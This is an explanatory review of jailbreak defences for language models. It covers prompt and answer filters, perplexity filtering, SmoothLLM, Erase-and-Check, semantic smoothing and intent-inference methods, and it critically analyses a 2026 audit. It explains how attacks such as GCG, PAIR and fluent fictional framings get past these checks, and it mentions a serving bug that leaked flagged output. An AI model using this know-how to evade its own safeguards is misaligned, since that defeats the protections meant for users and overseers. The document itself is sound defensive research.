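# The limits of jailbreak defences that screen prompts and answers

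## Jailbreaks, and the points at which a defence can act

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon, and companies that build products on them usually add their own rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that this training or these rules forbid. Some jailbreaks are crude, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules. Others come from automated searches, or from a second language model that keeps rewriting the request until the first model complies.

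Safety training has not ended jailbreaks, so developers also place checks, called guardrails or safety filters, around the model. A pre-generation defence checks or changes the prompt before the model starts to answer. A post-generation defence checks the model's answer before the user receives it. Both make the attacker's job harder. According to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), an attack on a guarded system succeeds only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still gives a harmful answer.

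### What counts as a successful attack

Another survey with the same short title, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gives a formal definition. An attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a jailbreak prompt, and the model responds. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge uses the original request because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

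A defence in a live system receives only the transformed version of a request and must infer the original, which whoever scores an experiment already has.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge scores as obtaining the forbidden help. Researchers need to state which judge they used because the rate depends on it. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) rescored identical outputs and found that measured success changed with the description of the request given to the judge.

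Attacks differ in how visible they are in a prompt's surface features, which are properties of the text itself, such as its words, characters or statistical likelihood. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which also proposes a defence, separates attacks that visibly manipulate a prompt's structure from attacks that keep the text coherent and change how the model interprets it. A semantic jailbreak uses fluent language and works through its meaning, so it contains no odd string for a filter to find and remove.

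A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that these jailbreaks worry developers most because an untrained person attempting a long technical process needs many detailed answers and cannot tell which are wrong. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes another defence, distinguishes an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows it exists but not its exact rule, and one who knows the rule and optimises against it. The paper claims no robustness against the third kind of attacker, and its experiments test only the first. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the reader knows which kind of attacker was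 tested.

### The path of one request

When a user sends a question to an assistant hosted on a company's servers, a defence can act before the model runs. It can block the prompt, pass it along, or rewrite it so that the model answers the altered version. Stopping an attack at this stage takes the least computation, but the defence also has the least evidence, because it must predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would do harm.

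The model then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Once the last token of the prompt has gone through the stack, the activations contain what the model will use to choose the first word of its answer. A detector can read them at that point and act before the answer begins. *HSF* (2024), short for hidden state filtering, is an early proposal for such a detector and uses the final layer's activations for the last few tokens. Only a party that runs the model, or has the cooperation of whoever does, can build this kind of detector. A firm that rents a model over the internet receives the text but not the activations.

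Next the model writes the answer token by token, computing new activations for each one. A post-generation defence can wait for the complete answer, which gives it the most evidence but keeps the user waiting. Many chat products show the text as the model writes it, so their defences have to judge an unfinished answer. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate, at every token, whether the full answer will be harmful; if the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the stream. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later system, which first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens together with the prompt. A classifier that reads an answer together with its prompt is called an exchange classifier.

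The last point at which a defence can act is delivery. A correct verdict is useless if the text has already gone out. In trials where Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack the system, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The cause was an error in the serving software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

If a model can run code or send messages, a check on its final answer comes too late to stop actions it has already taken, as Hong and colleagues note. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey jailbreaks of systems that can take such actions, add that a check on the user's message misses hostile text that enters later, through a web page the model retrieves or a note in its stored memory.

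### When a defence acts, and what it reads

When a defence acts is a separate question from which signal it reads. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of one activation-based defence and its weaknesses, makes this distinction in passing, but much of the literature does not make it clearly.

The signals fall roughly into four groups. A defence can look at the surface features of the wording. It can use intent recognition, inferring what the user is trying to achieve and judging that aim instead of the words. It can use a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe. Or it can read the protected model's activations. The groups overlap, since a guard classifier takes in the same words as a keyword filter, and intent recognition usually runs on a language model too. They differ in what the defence extracts from its input, and so in what an attacker has to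 change.

Each of these signals is available both before and after the answer begins, as systems from the surveys and from Anthropic's work show:

| Signal | Before the answer begins | Once there is answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose sequence of words is statistically improbable | A keyword list blocks answers that contain certain terms |
| Inferred intent | SelfDefend has a language model summarise what the prompt is after, then judge that summary | Backtranslation reconstructs the likely request from the answer, then judges the request |
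| Guard classifier's verdict | Prompt Guard labels the prompt | Llama Guard labels the answer, taking the prompt into account |
| Activations | HSF applies a small classifier to the end of the prompt | Constitutional Classifiers++ applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict harm, while the model writes |

Surveys classify jailbreak defences in different ways. Xu and colleagues sort them by stage: filters before the model, safety instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), retraining of the model, intervention while it generates, and filters afterwards. They list a perplexity filter alongside Hidden State Guard, which reads activations, as filters before the model, although an attacker would need different means to beat each one. Wang and colleagues record stage and technique separately, which is cleaner, but they put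 every detector that reads the model's internals in their middle stage, "intra-processing". Hong and colleagues divide detection into input-level, output-level and inner-state, so the first two categories are defined by place and the third by signal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) groups all detectors by signal, and its list includes two further internal signals, gradients (which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parameters or input) and logits (the raw scores from which the model picks its next token).

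SmoothLLM is an example of a defence that fits more than one category. It makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, has the model answer each copy, and takes a vote over the answers. Xu and colleagues class it as a filter that acts after the model, as do Wang and colleagues, while Mia and colleagues put it under input filtering and transformation. Both placements are defensible, because the method acts on both the prompt and the answers.

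A filter on prompts may fail because wording was a poor signal, or because the prompt alone did not contain enough evidence. A better signal fixes the first fault, and a later check fixes the second. An experiment that changes both the signal and the timing of the check cannot show which fault caused the failure.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

Most detectors return a score, higher for requests that look more like attacks, and somebody has to choose the level at which the system will act. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of detectors that read internal signals, write out the usual procedure. Take a set C of harmless requests, and let α be the share of them that the operator is prepared to flag by mistake. The threshold is then

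τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x), for all x in C,

and the detector flags any request that scores above τ. With 1,000 harmless requests and α at 1%, the threshold sits where only the ten highest-scoring of them exceed it. The choice of C matters, because real traffic that differs from the sample will produce a different share of mistakes.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. An operating point is a threshold and the two rates it gives. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless request. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages the true-positive rate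 over all false-positive rates, including those that no operator would accept.

How low the false-positive rate has to be depends on how rare attacks are. Take a million requests, of which 100 are attacks (an assumed figure), and a detector that catches 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are right, or 0.9%. At 0.1% it flags about 1,000 harmless requests, and about 8% of the flags are right. For even half of them to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, one harmless request in 11,000. In general, if a is the share of attacks in the traffic,

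share of flags that are right = (TPR × a) / (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)),

where TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. When a is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless FPR is tiny as well. A false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent in a laboratory test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. In this traffic it would mean 10,000 people refused for the sake of 90 attacks. Cunningham and colleagues, for their part, set the exchange classifier in their first tests to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats.

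A system can respond to a flag with a further check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, a check that needs little computing covers all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing, and the user may never notice it.

The ten missed attacks also matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%. Real attempts are not independent. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who reads each refusal and revises the prompt, which should raise the chance of success above 65%.

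### The case for looking inside the model

Defences that screen prompts cannot measure harm directly, so they rely on proxies. A keyword filter checks for certain words, and a guard classifier measures how closely a prompt resembles the examples in its training data. Intent recognition comes closer to measuring harm, but it still depends on what the user chose to write. An attacker who can change what a defence measures while keeping the prompt harmful can get past it.

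*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which proposes a detector based on internal representations, argues that keyword rules need little computing but fail against paraphrase. It says classifiers and language models that look for intent are more robust, but add computing and give attackers a new target. *SALLIE* (2026), which also proposes an internal detector, says outside defences may need extra computing for a guard model, more text generation, or several runs of the protected model for each request.

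Detectors that read a model's internal signals are meant to avoid both problems. To answer a disguised question, a model has to identify, at least in part, what is being asked, and its activations should show some trace of this however the prompt is phrased. Tehabsim and colleagues give this as the reason for building such detectors, and *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks and harmless prompts were easier to separate by internal representations than by text. The detectors also add almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and a small classifier can read them.

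The claim that internal detectors need less computation seems plausible. The claim that they are more robust is less certain, because a pattern in activations is also only a proxy for harm. The detector learns which patterns accompanied harm in its training examples, and a new attack may produce different ones. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare outside and internal detectors on the same attacks, at the same low false-positive rate, with attackers who know which detector they face.

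## Defences that look at the wording of a prompt

In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed several defences that work on a prompt's surface features. Most responded to one attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appeared in 2023. GCG is an automatic search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, usually at the end, and keeps replacing tokens until the model stops refusing. The added string usually looks like gibberish.

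Five defences cover the main approaches: perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check, Semantic Smoothing and Self-Denoised Smoothing. Each assumes something about what an attack looks like, and GCG strings mostly fit these assumptions. The audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested all five on fluent jailbreaks that may not fit those assumptions.

### Perplexity filtering

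A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur into one score, which is low for predictable text and high for odd text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula for a text W of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = 1 to n.

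The term −log Pr measures how unlikely a token is according to the model, in units called nats. A token that the model gives a 5% probability scores about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 22,000 scores about 10.

A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short odd stretch, because the ordinary text around it lowers the average. For example, a prompt might have 40 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by 20 odd ones at 10 nats each. The mean is 5.33 nats per token, so the prompt's perplexity is exp(5.33), or about 207. The odd stretch alone has a perplexity of exp(10), about 22,000, compared with about 20 for the ordinary text. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the whole prompt but catch the odd stretch if it scored that stretch separately. For this reason, some filters score the prompt in short windows and flag it if any window is too high.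 According to Pratap and colleagues, an earlier study by Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters on five small open models. One scores the whole prompt, and the other scores it in ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. On every model, at most 1% of the GCG prompts got through.

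Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the search had to keep the added string fluent. Most of the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at that point the attack worked hardly better than asking the harmful question directly. Shorter strings were harder to catch, partly because they can share a window with ordinary words that dilute their score. They concluded that the filter was difficult to evade with the search tools of 2023.

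Other attacks avoid that difficulty by having a language model write the prompt, so it is fluent from the start. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is a report on protecting Google's Gemini models from hostile instructions hidden in material they read. It found that a perplexity filter worked very well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

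The filter also flags harmless prompts. When Jain and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%. Rates ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. They judged that refusing so many users would be untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence. The Gemini report warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may score high even when there is no attack.

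An example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows why perplexity cannot track harm. Under GPT-2, an older language model, the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises it to 1,045. A perplexity filter works only when attacks are worded more oddly than ordinary prompts, so it misses fluent jailbreaks.

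### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG strings are fragile. On two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, changing a tenth of the characters in the string could cut the attack success rate to below 1%. Their defence uses this in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share q of the characters at random. The defence does not know where an attack string might be, so the changes can fall anywhere.
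3. Have the model answer every copy, and have a judge label each answer as jailbroken or safe.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

The guarantee depends on a property that Robey and colleagues call k-instability. An added string is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Let p be the probability that the random changes break the attack in one copy. With ten copies, the defence succeeds if at least five are safe, so

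probability of success = Σ C(10, t) × pᵗ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed over t = 5 to 10,

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. If p is 0.7, the defence works about 95% of the time. If p is 0.2, it works about 3% of the time. A single altered copy would have stopped the attack 20% of the time, so here the vote makes things worse. Voting amplifies whatever the typical copy does, and it helps only if the typical copy breaks the attack.

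The value of p depends on where the changes fall. In Robey and colleagues' Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. With q at 10%, the defence changes 16 characters, and about nine of them land in the string. An attack that fails after five changes to the string will nearly always break, and one that needs eight will break in roughly four copies out of five. If the attack can survive any 16 changes, p is zero and the formula gives no guarantee of protection. A semantic jailbreak is likely to survive them, because a reader, human or machine, can usually follow a story with a few typing errors.

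SmoothLLM did very well against GCG in early tests. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. SmoothLLM with more than six copies of the prompt brought both rates below 1%. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better. SmoothLLM was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises fluent prompts for another. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by 60% in relative terms, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

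The noise also damages ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The method needs a full model answer for each copy.

### Erase-and-Check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, try to remove the added string rather than disturb it. Their method, Erase-and-Check, needs a safety filter, meaning any program that labels a text harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method flags the prompt.

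The guarantee follows almost at once. Suppose someone takes a harmful request P and adds a string s of at most d tokens. One of the erasures removes exactly s and leaves P, so the filter gets to examine P in its original form. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and averaging over a set of harmful requests, the theorem states that

average of Erase-and-Check(P + s) ≥ average of filter(P), for every s of at most d tokens.

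The result holds for any string within the limit, including strings from attacks not yet invented. The guarantee is also easy to measure, because nobody has to run an attack. Kumar and colleagues ran the bare filter on plain AdvBench requests. A filter built on Llama 2 recognised 92% of them, and DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, recognised all 120 in its test set. Those figures are also the certified detection rates under attack. On harmless prompts, the two versions gave the right label about 97% and 98% of the time, respectively.

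The condition can fail in several ways. If d is 20, the theorem doesn't cover a string of 21 tokens, because the longest erasure leaves P with one extra token attached, and the filter may not recognise P in that form. The theorem also gives no protection against a harmful request that the filter would have missed anyway. For semantic jailbreaks the bigger problem is that P may not be in the prompt at all. If an attacker has rewritten the request as part of a story, erasing tokens can't recover the original sentence. The filter may still recognise the story as harmful, but not because of the erasing.

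Kumar and colleagues extended the method to strings inserted in the middle of a prompt and to single tokens scattered through it. Both extensions assume that the attacker adds text but leaves the original words in place, and the number of versions to check grows quickly. They also tried shortcuts that carry no guarantee. One of these, checking a random 30% of the erased versions, detected more than 90% of prompts with a 20-token string from a GCG attack adapted to the DistilBERT filter. The filter alone missed all of these prompts.

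### Defences that rewrite the prompt

Random noise obscures a prompt's meaning for the model, whether or not the prompt is an attack. Two methods from 2024 are designed to preserve that meaning.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced Semantic Smoothing in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. The method uses a language model to produce several rewritten copies of the prompt, has the protected model answer each one, and takes a vote as SmoothLLM does. Each rewrite corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its verb tense, substitutes synonyms, translates it, summarises it, paraphrases it or reformats it. Correcting the spelling can destroy a GCG string but does nothing to a well-written story, whereas a summary may drop the story and leave only the request. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt,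 rewarding it when the model refused attacks and when it answered ordinary prompts correctly. The network learned to choose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and light corrections more often for harmless prompts.

They compared the method with its predecessors on Vicuna. "Reused" attacks in the table below are prompts made for the undefended model, and "adapted" attacks were run directly against the defended one. AutoDAN is an automated search that refines hand-written jailbreaks while keeping them readable. The last column gives the share of ordinary formatting instructions that the model still followed. All figures are percentages.

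| Defence | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | AutoDAN, reused | PAIR, adapted | AutoDAN, adapted | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 90 | 46.8 |
| SmoothLLM (swapped characters) | 0 | 46 | 56 | 48 | 56 | 18.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 28 | 60 | 22.9 |
| Semantic Smoothing (learned choice) | 2 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 44.2 |

Semantic Smoothing's main advance was that it kept nearly all of the model's usefulness. But the weakness against fluent attacks was already visible in 2024. All three defences stopped GCG almost completely, while an adapted PAIR attack succeeded at least 28% of the time against each of them, and an adapted AutoDAN attack at least 42%.

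Semantic Smoothing assumes that rewriting a prompt can remove the attack and keep the request. This is plausible when the framing around a harmful question can be removed without changing the question. When the framing itself conveys the request, a rewrite that preserves the prompt's meaning keeps both the attack and the request.

Self-Denoised Smoothing, from much the same team, adds random noise to a prompt and then repairs it. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, blank out some of the words at random, ask the model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning, and pass the repaired prompt back to the model. They repeat this on several copies and take a vote. If more than 60% of the words are blank, they delete the gaps instead, because filling that many might change the meaning.

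The method's certificate covers text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It guarantees that the label stays the same if an attacker replaces no more than a stated share of the words. A forerunner, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), describes the same process. For jailbreaks there are only experimental results. On Vicuna with 30% of the words blanked out, the defended model refused every reused GCG attack and 86% of reused PAIR attacks. It refused 68% of PAIR attacks adapted to the defence, compared with 28% for the undefended model. The defence assumes that filling the gaps will remove the attack. A GCG string has no natural completion, so the model replaces it with something else. But if the attack is a coherent story, the model may restore the missing words because they are the natural completion.

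A defence that adds noise can appear to let attacks through even when the model has given the attacker nothing. In these tests, when SmoothLLM changed too many characters, Vicuna tended to reply that it did not understand the question, and Ji and colleagues did not count that reply as a successful defence. SmoothLLM's score against reused GCG attacks was 86% when it changed 10% of the characters and 24% when it changed 30%. Robey and colleagues saw the same reply in their experiments and noted that several widely used judges label it a jailbreak.

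### The audit of August 2026

Pratap and colleagues ran the five methods, along with a conversation monitor, on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 single-message jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. The prompts were fluent, and nobody had tuned them to any particular defence. They used the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 to label whether each answer gave meaningful help, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

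For each method they wrote down the assumption and the pattern that should appear if fluent jailbreaks violate it. They report that they fixed these predictions before looking at the results:

- Perplexity filtering should detect almost nothing at any threshold.
- SmoothLLM should leave the attack success rate at or above its undefended level, however many copies it uses.
- Erase-and-Check should give the same result however much of the prompt it erases.
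- Semantic Smoothing should carry the harmful request through every rewrite, leaving success at or above the undefended level.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing should rebuild the attack, so that the outcome depends on the model.

This is a better design than most tests of defences have, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to its assumption, and a specific prediction helps tell the cases apart. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

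| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33 | 24 | 56 | 0 |
| Perplexity filtering | 11.53 | 11 | 52 | 0 to 5 |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17 | 38 | 49 | 0 to 4 |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16 | 20 | 43 | 0 to 11 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.00 | 32 | 62.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.66 | 36 | 28 | 0 |

No defence lowered the mean by more than 2.67 percentage points, and two raised it. The largest increase was on Microsoft's Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM.

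The perplexity result is the most convincing. The perplexity detector flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 records. Those records are the same 100 prompts, counted for six models at five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be. Still, zero detections out of 100 makes a true detection rate above about 4% unlikely for prompts like these. The result also agrees with the formula and the Gemini report. Pratap and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attacks score at or below the range of harmless prompts, but they publish no perplexity scores for either group.

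The Erase-and-Check prediction was also correct. Mean success was 13.16% whether the method erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (50% was 198 tokens on average). No prompt produced a mix of safe and unsafe versions.

There is less evidence on SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues ran it only with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of characters changed, so they did not test whether more copies would help.

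The prediction for Self-Denoised Smoothing did poorly. Without the defence, attacks succeeded only against Phi-4 and Granite, and on Granite the defence halved the success rate, from 56% to 28%. Pratap and colleagues explain that the blanks sometimes remove enough of the story to help a weakly trained model. That may be right, but they offered it after the fact, and it implies that the method sometimes works as its designers intended. The run also lost 43 of its 600 conversations to software errors.

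### How far the audit's numbers can be trusted

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could only match that result or worsen it. The means therefore depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite. The average rate for those two models is 40% without a defence, and it falls to about 32% under perplexity filtering, Erase-and-Check and Self-Denoised Smoothing. It rises to 43.5% under SmoothLLM and to about 47% under Semantic Smoothing. These results are more favourable to the defences than the six-model means, but 32% is still high.

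The same problem affects one of the audit's headline claims, that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the undefended model. Seven of the 11 are on models that started at zero and so could not improve. Of the ten combinations that could have improved or worsened, four got worse and six got better.

Although there are 13,800 records in total, 6,000 belong to the conversation monitor, and much of the rest is the same 100 prompts under different settings. The prompts were also public, so developers may well have trained recent models to refuse them, which could explain why four models did so without a defence. New prompts might have left more for the defences to block.

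Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise on Phi-4, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. They made 30 such comparisons and state that they did not correct for the number. A simple correction divides the usual limit of 5% by 30, giving about 0.17%. The p-value for Phi-4 is far above this stricter limit, but Granite's improvement under Self-Denoised Smoothing easily meets it.

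The perplexity row is stranger, because Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% under a detector that never fired. If the filter let every prompt through unchanged, the rate should have stayed about the same. The audit's own test gives a p-value of about 0.016 for 24 and 11 successes out of 100, so this fall is harder to explain by chance than the rise under SmoothLLM.

One possible cause is a second rule in the same filter. The audit mentions a "token-ratio" rule that filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, or 27%, even though none of them had a high perplexity score. It does not define the rule or report what happened to those records. If the rule blocked prompts, it may have stopped some attacks on Phi-4. The claim that every successful jailbreak passed the filter would then be true but misleading.

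The numbers fit this explanation badly, however. Blocking 27% of the prompts at random would have cut the share of attacks that worked from 24% to about 18% for Phi-4 and from 56% to about 41% for Granite. Phi-4's rate fell much further than that, and Granite's fell much less, to 52%. If the rule looks only at the prompt, it would have blocked the same prompts for both models. For blocking alone to produce these figures, it would have had to remove about 13 prompts that worked on Phi-4 but only four that worked on Granite, although Granite complied with more than twice as many. Blocking also cannot explain why Gemma, which had refused everything without the filter, complied with 5% of attacks with it in place.

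Differences between runs therefore probably explain at least part of the result. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and the undefended models answered each prompt only once. The Erase-and-Check results also suggest that the runs differed. As published, this defence either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model more likely to answer. Yet DeepSeek's success rate rose from zero to 11% under it, which seems too large a change to attribute to chance. Either the conditions differed in some way the audit does not describe, or its version of the defence is not the published one.

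The second possibility has some support. In 283 records, every erased version is marked "unsafe", yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. The published rule flags a prompt if even one version is labelled harmful, so none of the 283 should have got through. "Unsafe" may refer to something other than the safety filter's verdict, but nothing in the audit indicates this. The audit may also have tested a weaker version of Semantic Smoothing. The listed settings specify seven rewritten copies but do not mention the trained network that chooses the rewrites. In the 2024 experiments on Vicuna, choosing rewrites at random let through 44% of reused PAIR attacks, compared with 20% with the network.

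The audit attributes the rise from 24% to 38% to the defence itself. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the request readable but disturb the wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. This is plausible, but they did not test their prediction that more noise should make the effect larger. Another possibility is that the judge may have scored confused replies as jailbreaks. That seems less likely, because the judge was instructed to look for meaningful help, and in the 2024 tests SmoothLLM's score had not yet dropped with a tenth of the characters changed. Ordinary variation between runs is harder to rule out, because the same model's rate moved 13 points under a filter that supposedly did nothing. Running the undefended Phi-4 several times on the same 100 prompts would show how much its rate varies.

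## Defences that infer what the user wants

A fluent jailbreak gets past a wording filter because its wording is ordinary. The obvious alternative is to infer what the sender wants and judge that instead. Pratap and colleagues, whose August 2026 audit found that five wording-based defences gave little protection, conclude that a defence against fluent attacks has to assess intent. Other researchers had already built defences of this kind. They all assume that the text contains the intent, that a reader can recover it, and that a system that recognises a harmful intent will refuse.

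### What "intent" means

The word "intent" can refer to three things. The user's aim is what they plan to do with the answer. The expressed aim is the aim a careful reader would infer from the text. The potential harm is the harm anyone could do with the answer, whatever the user wanted.

Suppose two people ask an assistant, in the same words, which household cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. One has inherited a cupboard full of old bottles and wants to store them safely, while the other wants to hurt a housemate. The expressed aim and the potential harm are the same in both cases, so a defence that receives only the text has to treat both people alike, however well it understands language.

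Such a defence can at most estimate p, the share of people sending this text who would misuse the answer. In a simple model, refusing is right when

p × H > (1 − p) × B,

where H is the extra harm that a malicious sender could do with the answer, and B is the benefit to an honest one. Manufacturers print warnings about mixing on the bottles, so H is small and the assistant should answer both people. For instructions to make a nerve agent, H is so large that refusing is right even if almost everyone who asks is a curious student. The potential harm settles both cases. Intent affects the decision only through p, so it matters most for answers of middling danger, where a few words of context can change p a great deal.

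An answer can also do harm that nobody intended. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 455 innocent questions about pictures whose helpful answers could lead to an accident or harm someone's interests. A defence that looks only for bad intent would miss these risks.

In jailbreak research, "intent" nearly always means the expressed aim. Many experiments treat the undisguised request as the true intent. In others, people read a prompt and write down what they think the sender wants. None of the experiments below measured what real users were planning.

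### Asking the model what the user wants

Intention Analysis, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only extra instructions. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes two instructions that the model receives in turn. The first is to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, without answering it yet. The second is to answer while following its safety rules. A shorter version combines the two steps. Because the method involves no training, it is limited by how well the model can already read intentions.

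Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, separate the statement of the aim from the decision to refuse. Their method, whose name stands for Safety-Aware Intent Defense, has four steps:

1. The protected model summarises the prompt as one or more short statements of what the user wants, leaving out stories, examples and formatting. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, the system splits it and the model summarises each part.
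2. The system adds a fixed opening phrase to each statement and sends it to the model as a new request.
3. A keyword check looks for a refusal in each reply.
4. If the model refused any of the statements, the system refuses the whole prompt. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

Safety training works best on plainly worded requests, so the summary is meant to restate a disguised request plainly. The check in the third step uses only the text of the replies, so it needs no access to activations.

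For each model, Chen and colleagues chose from 50 candidates the opening phrase that led it to refuse the most harmful requests while still answering a set minimum share of harmless ones. The choice had a large effect. With Guanaco, for example, the short opening "Can I" did well on both measures, while a wordier and more polite opening led the model to refuse far fewer harmful requests. A model's reaction to a harmful aim therefore depends on phrasing even after the disguise is removed.

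Refusing a prompt if any statement fails makes it harder to hide one harmful aim among several harmless ones, but it also makes false alarms more likely as the number of statements grows. If the model had an independent 2% chance of refusing each harmless statement, the system would refuse about 10% of harmless prompts that contain five statements.

Chen and colleagues tested SAID on four models from 2023 against six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. A judge scored each answer for harm from 1 (safe) to 5. Another test scored the quality of answers to 800 ordinary prompts, also out of 5.

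| Model | Harm: no defence | Harm: Intention Analysis | Harm: SAID | Quality: no defence | Quality: Intention Analysis | Quality: SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco 13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 |

On three of the four models, the two defences were about equally safe, but SAID kept the models more useful. On Guanaco, SAID did worse against DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, than it did on average. Its harm score against that attack was 1.94, and another defence did better.

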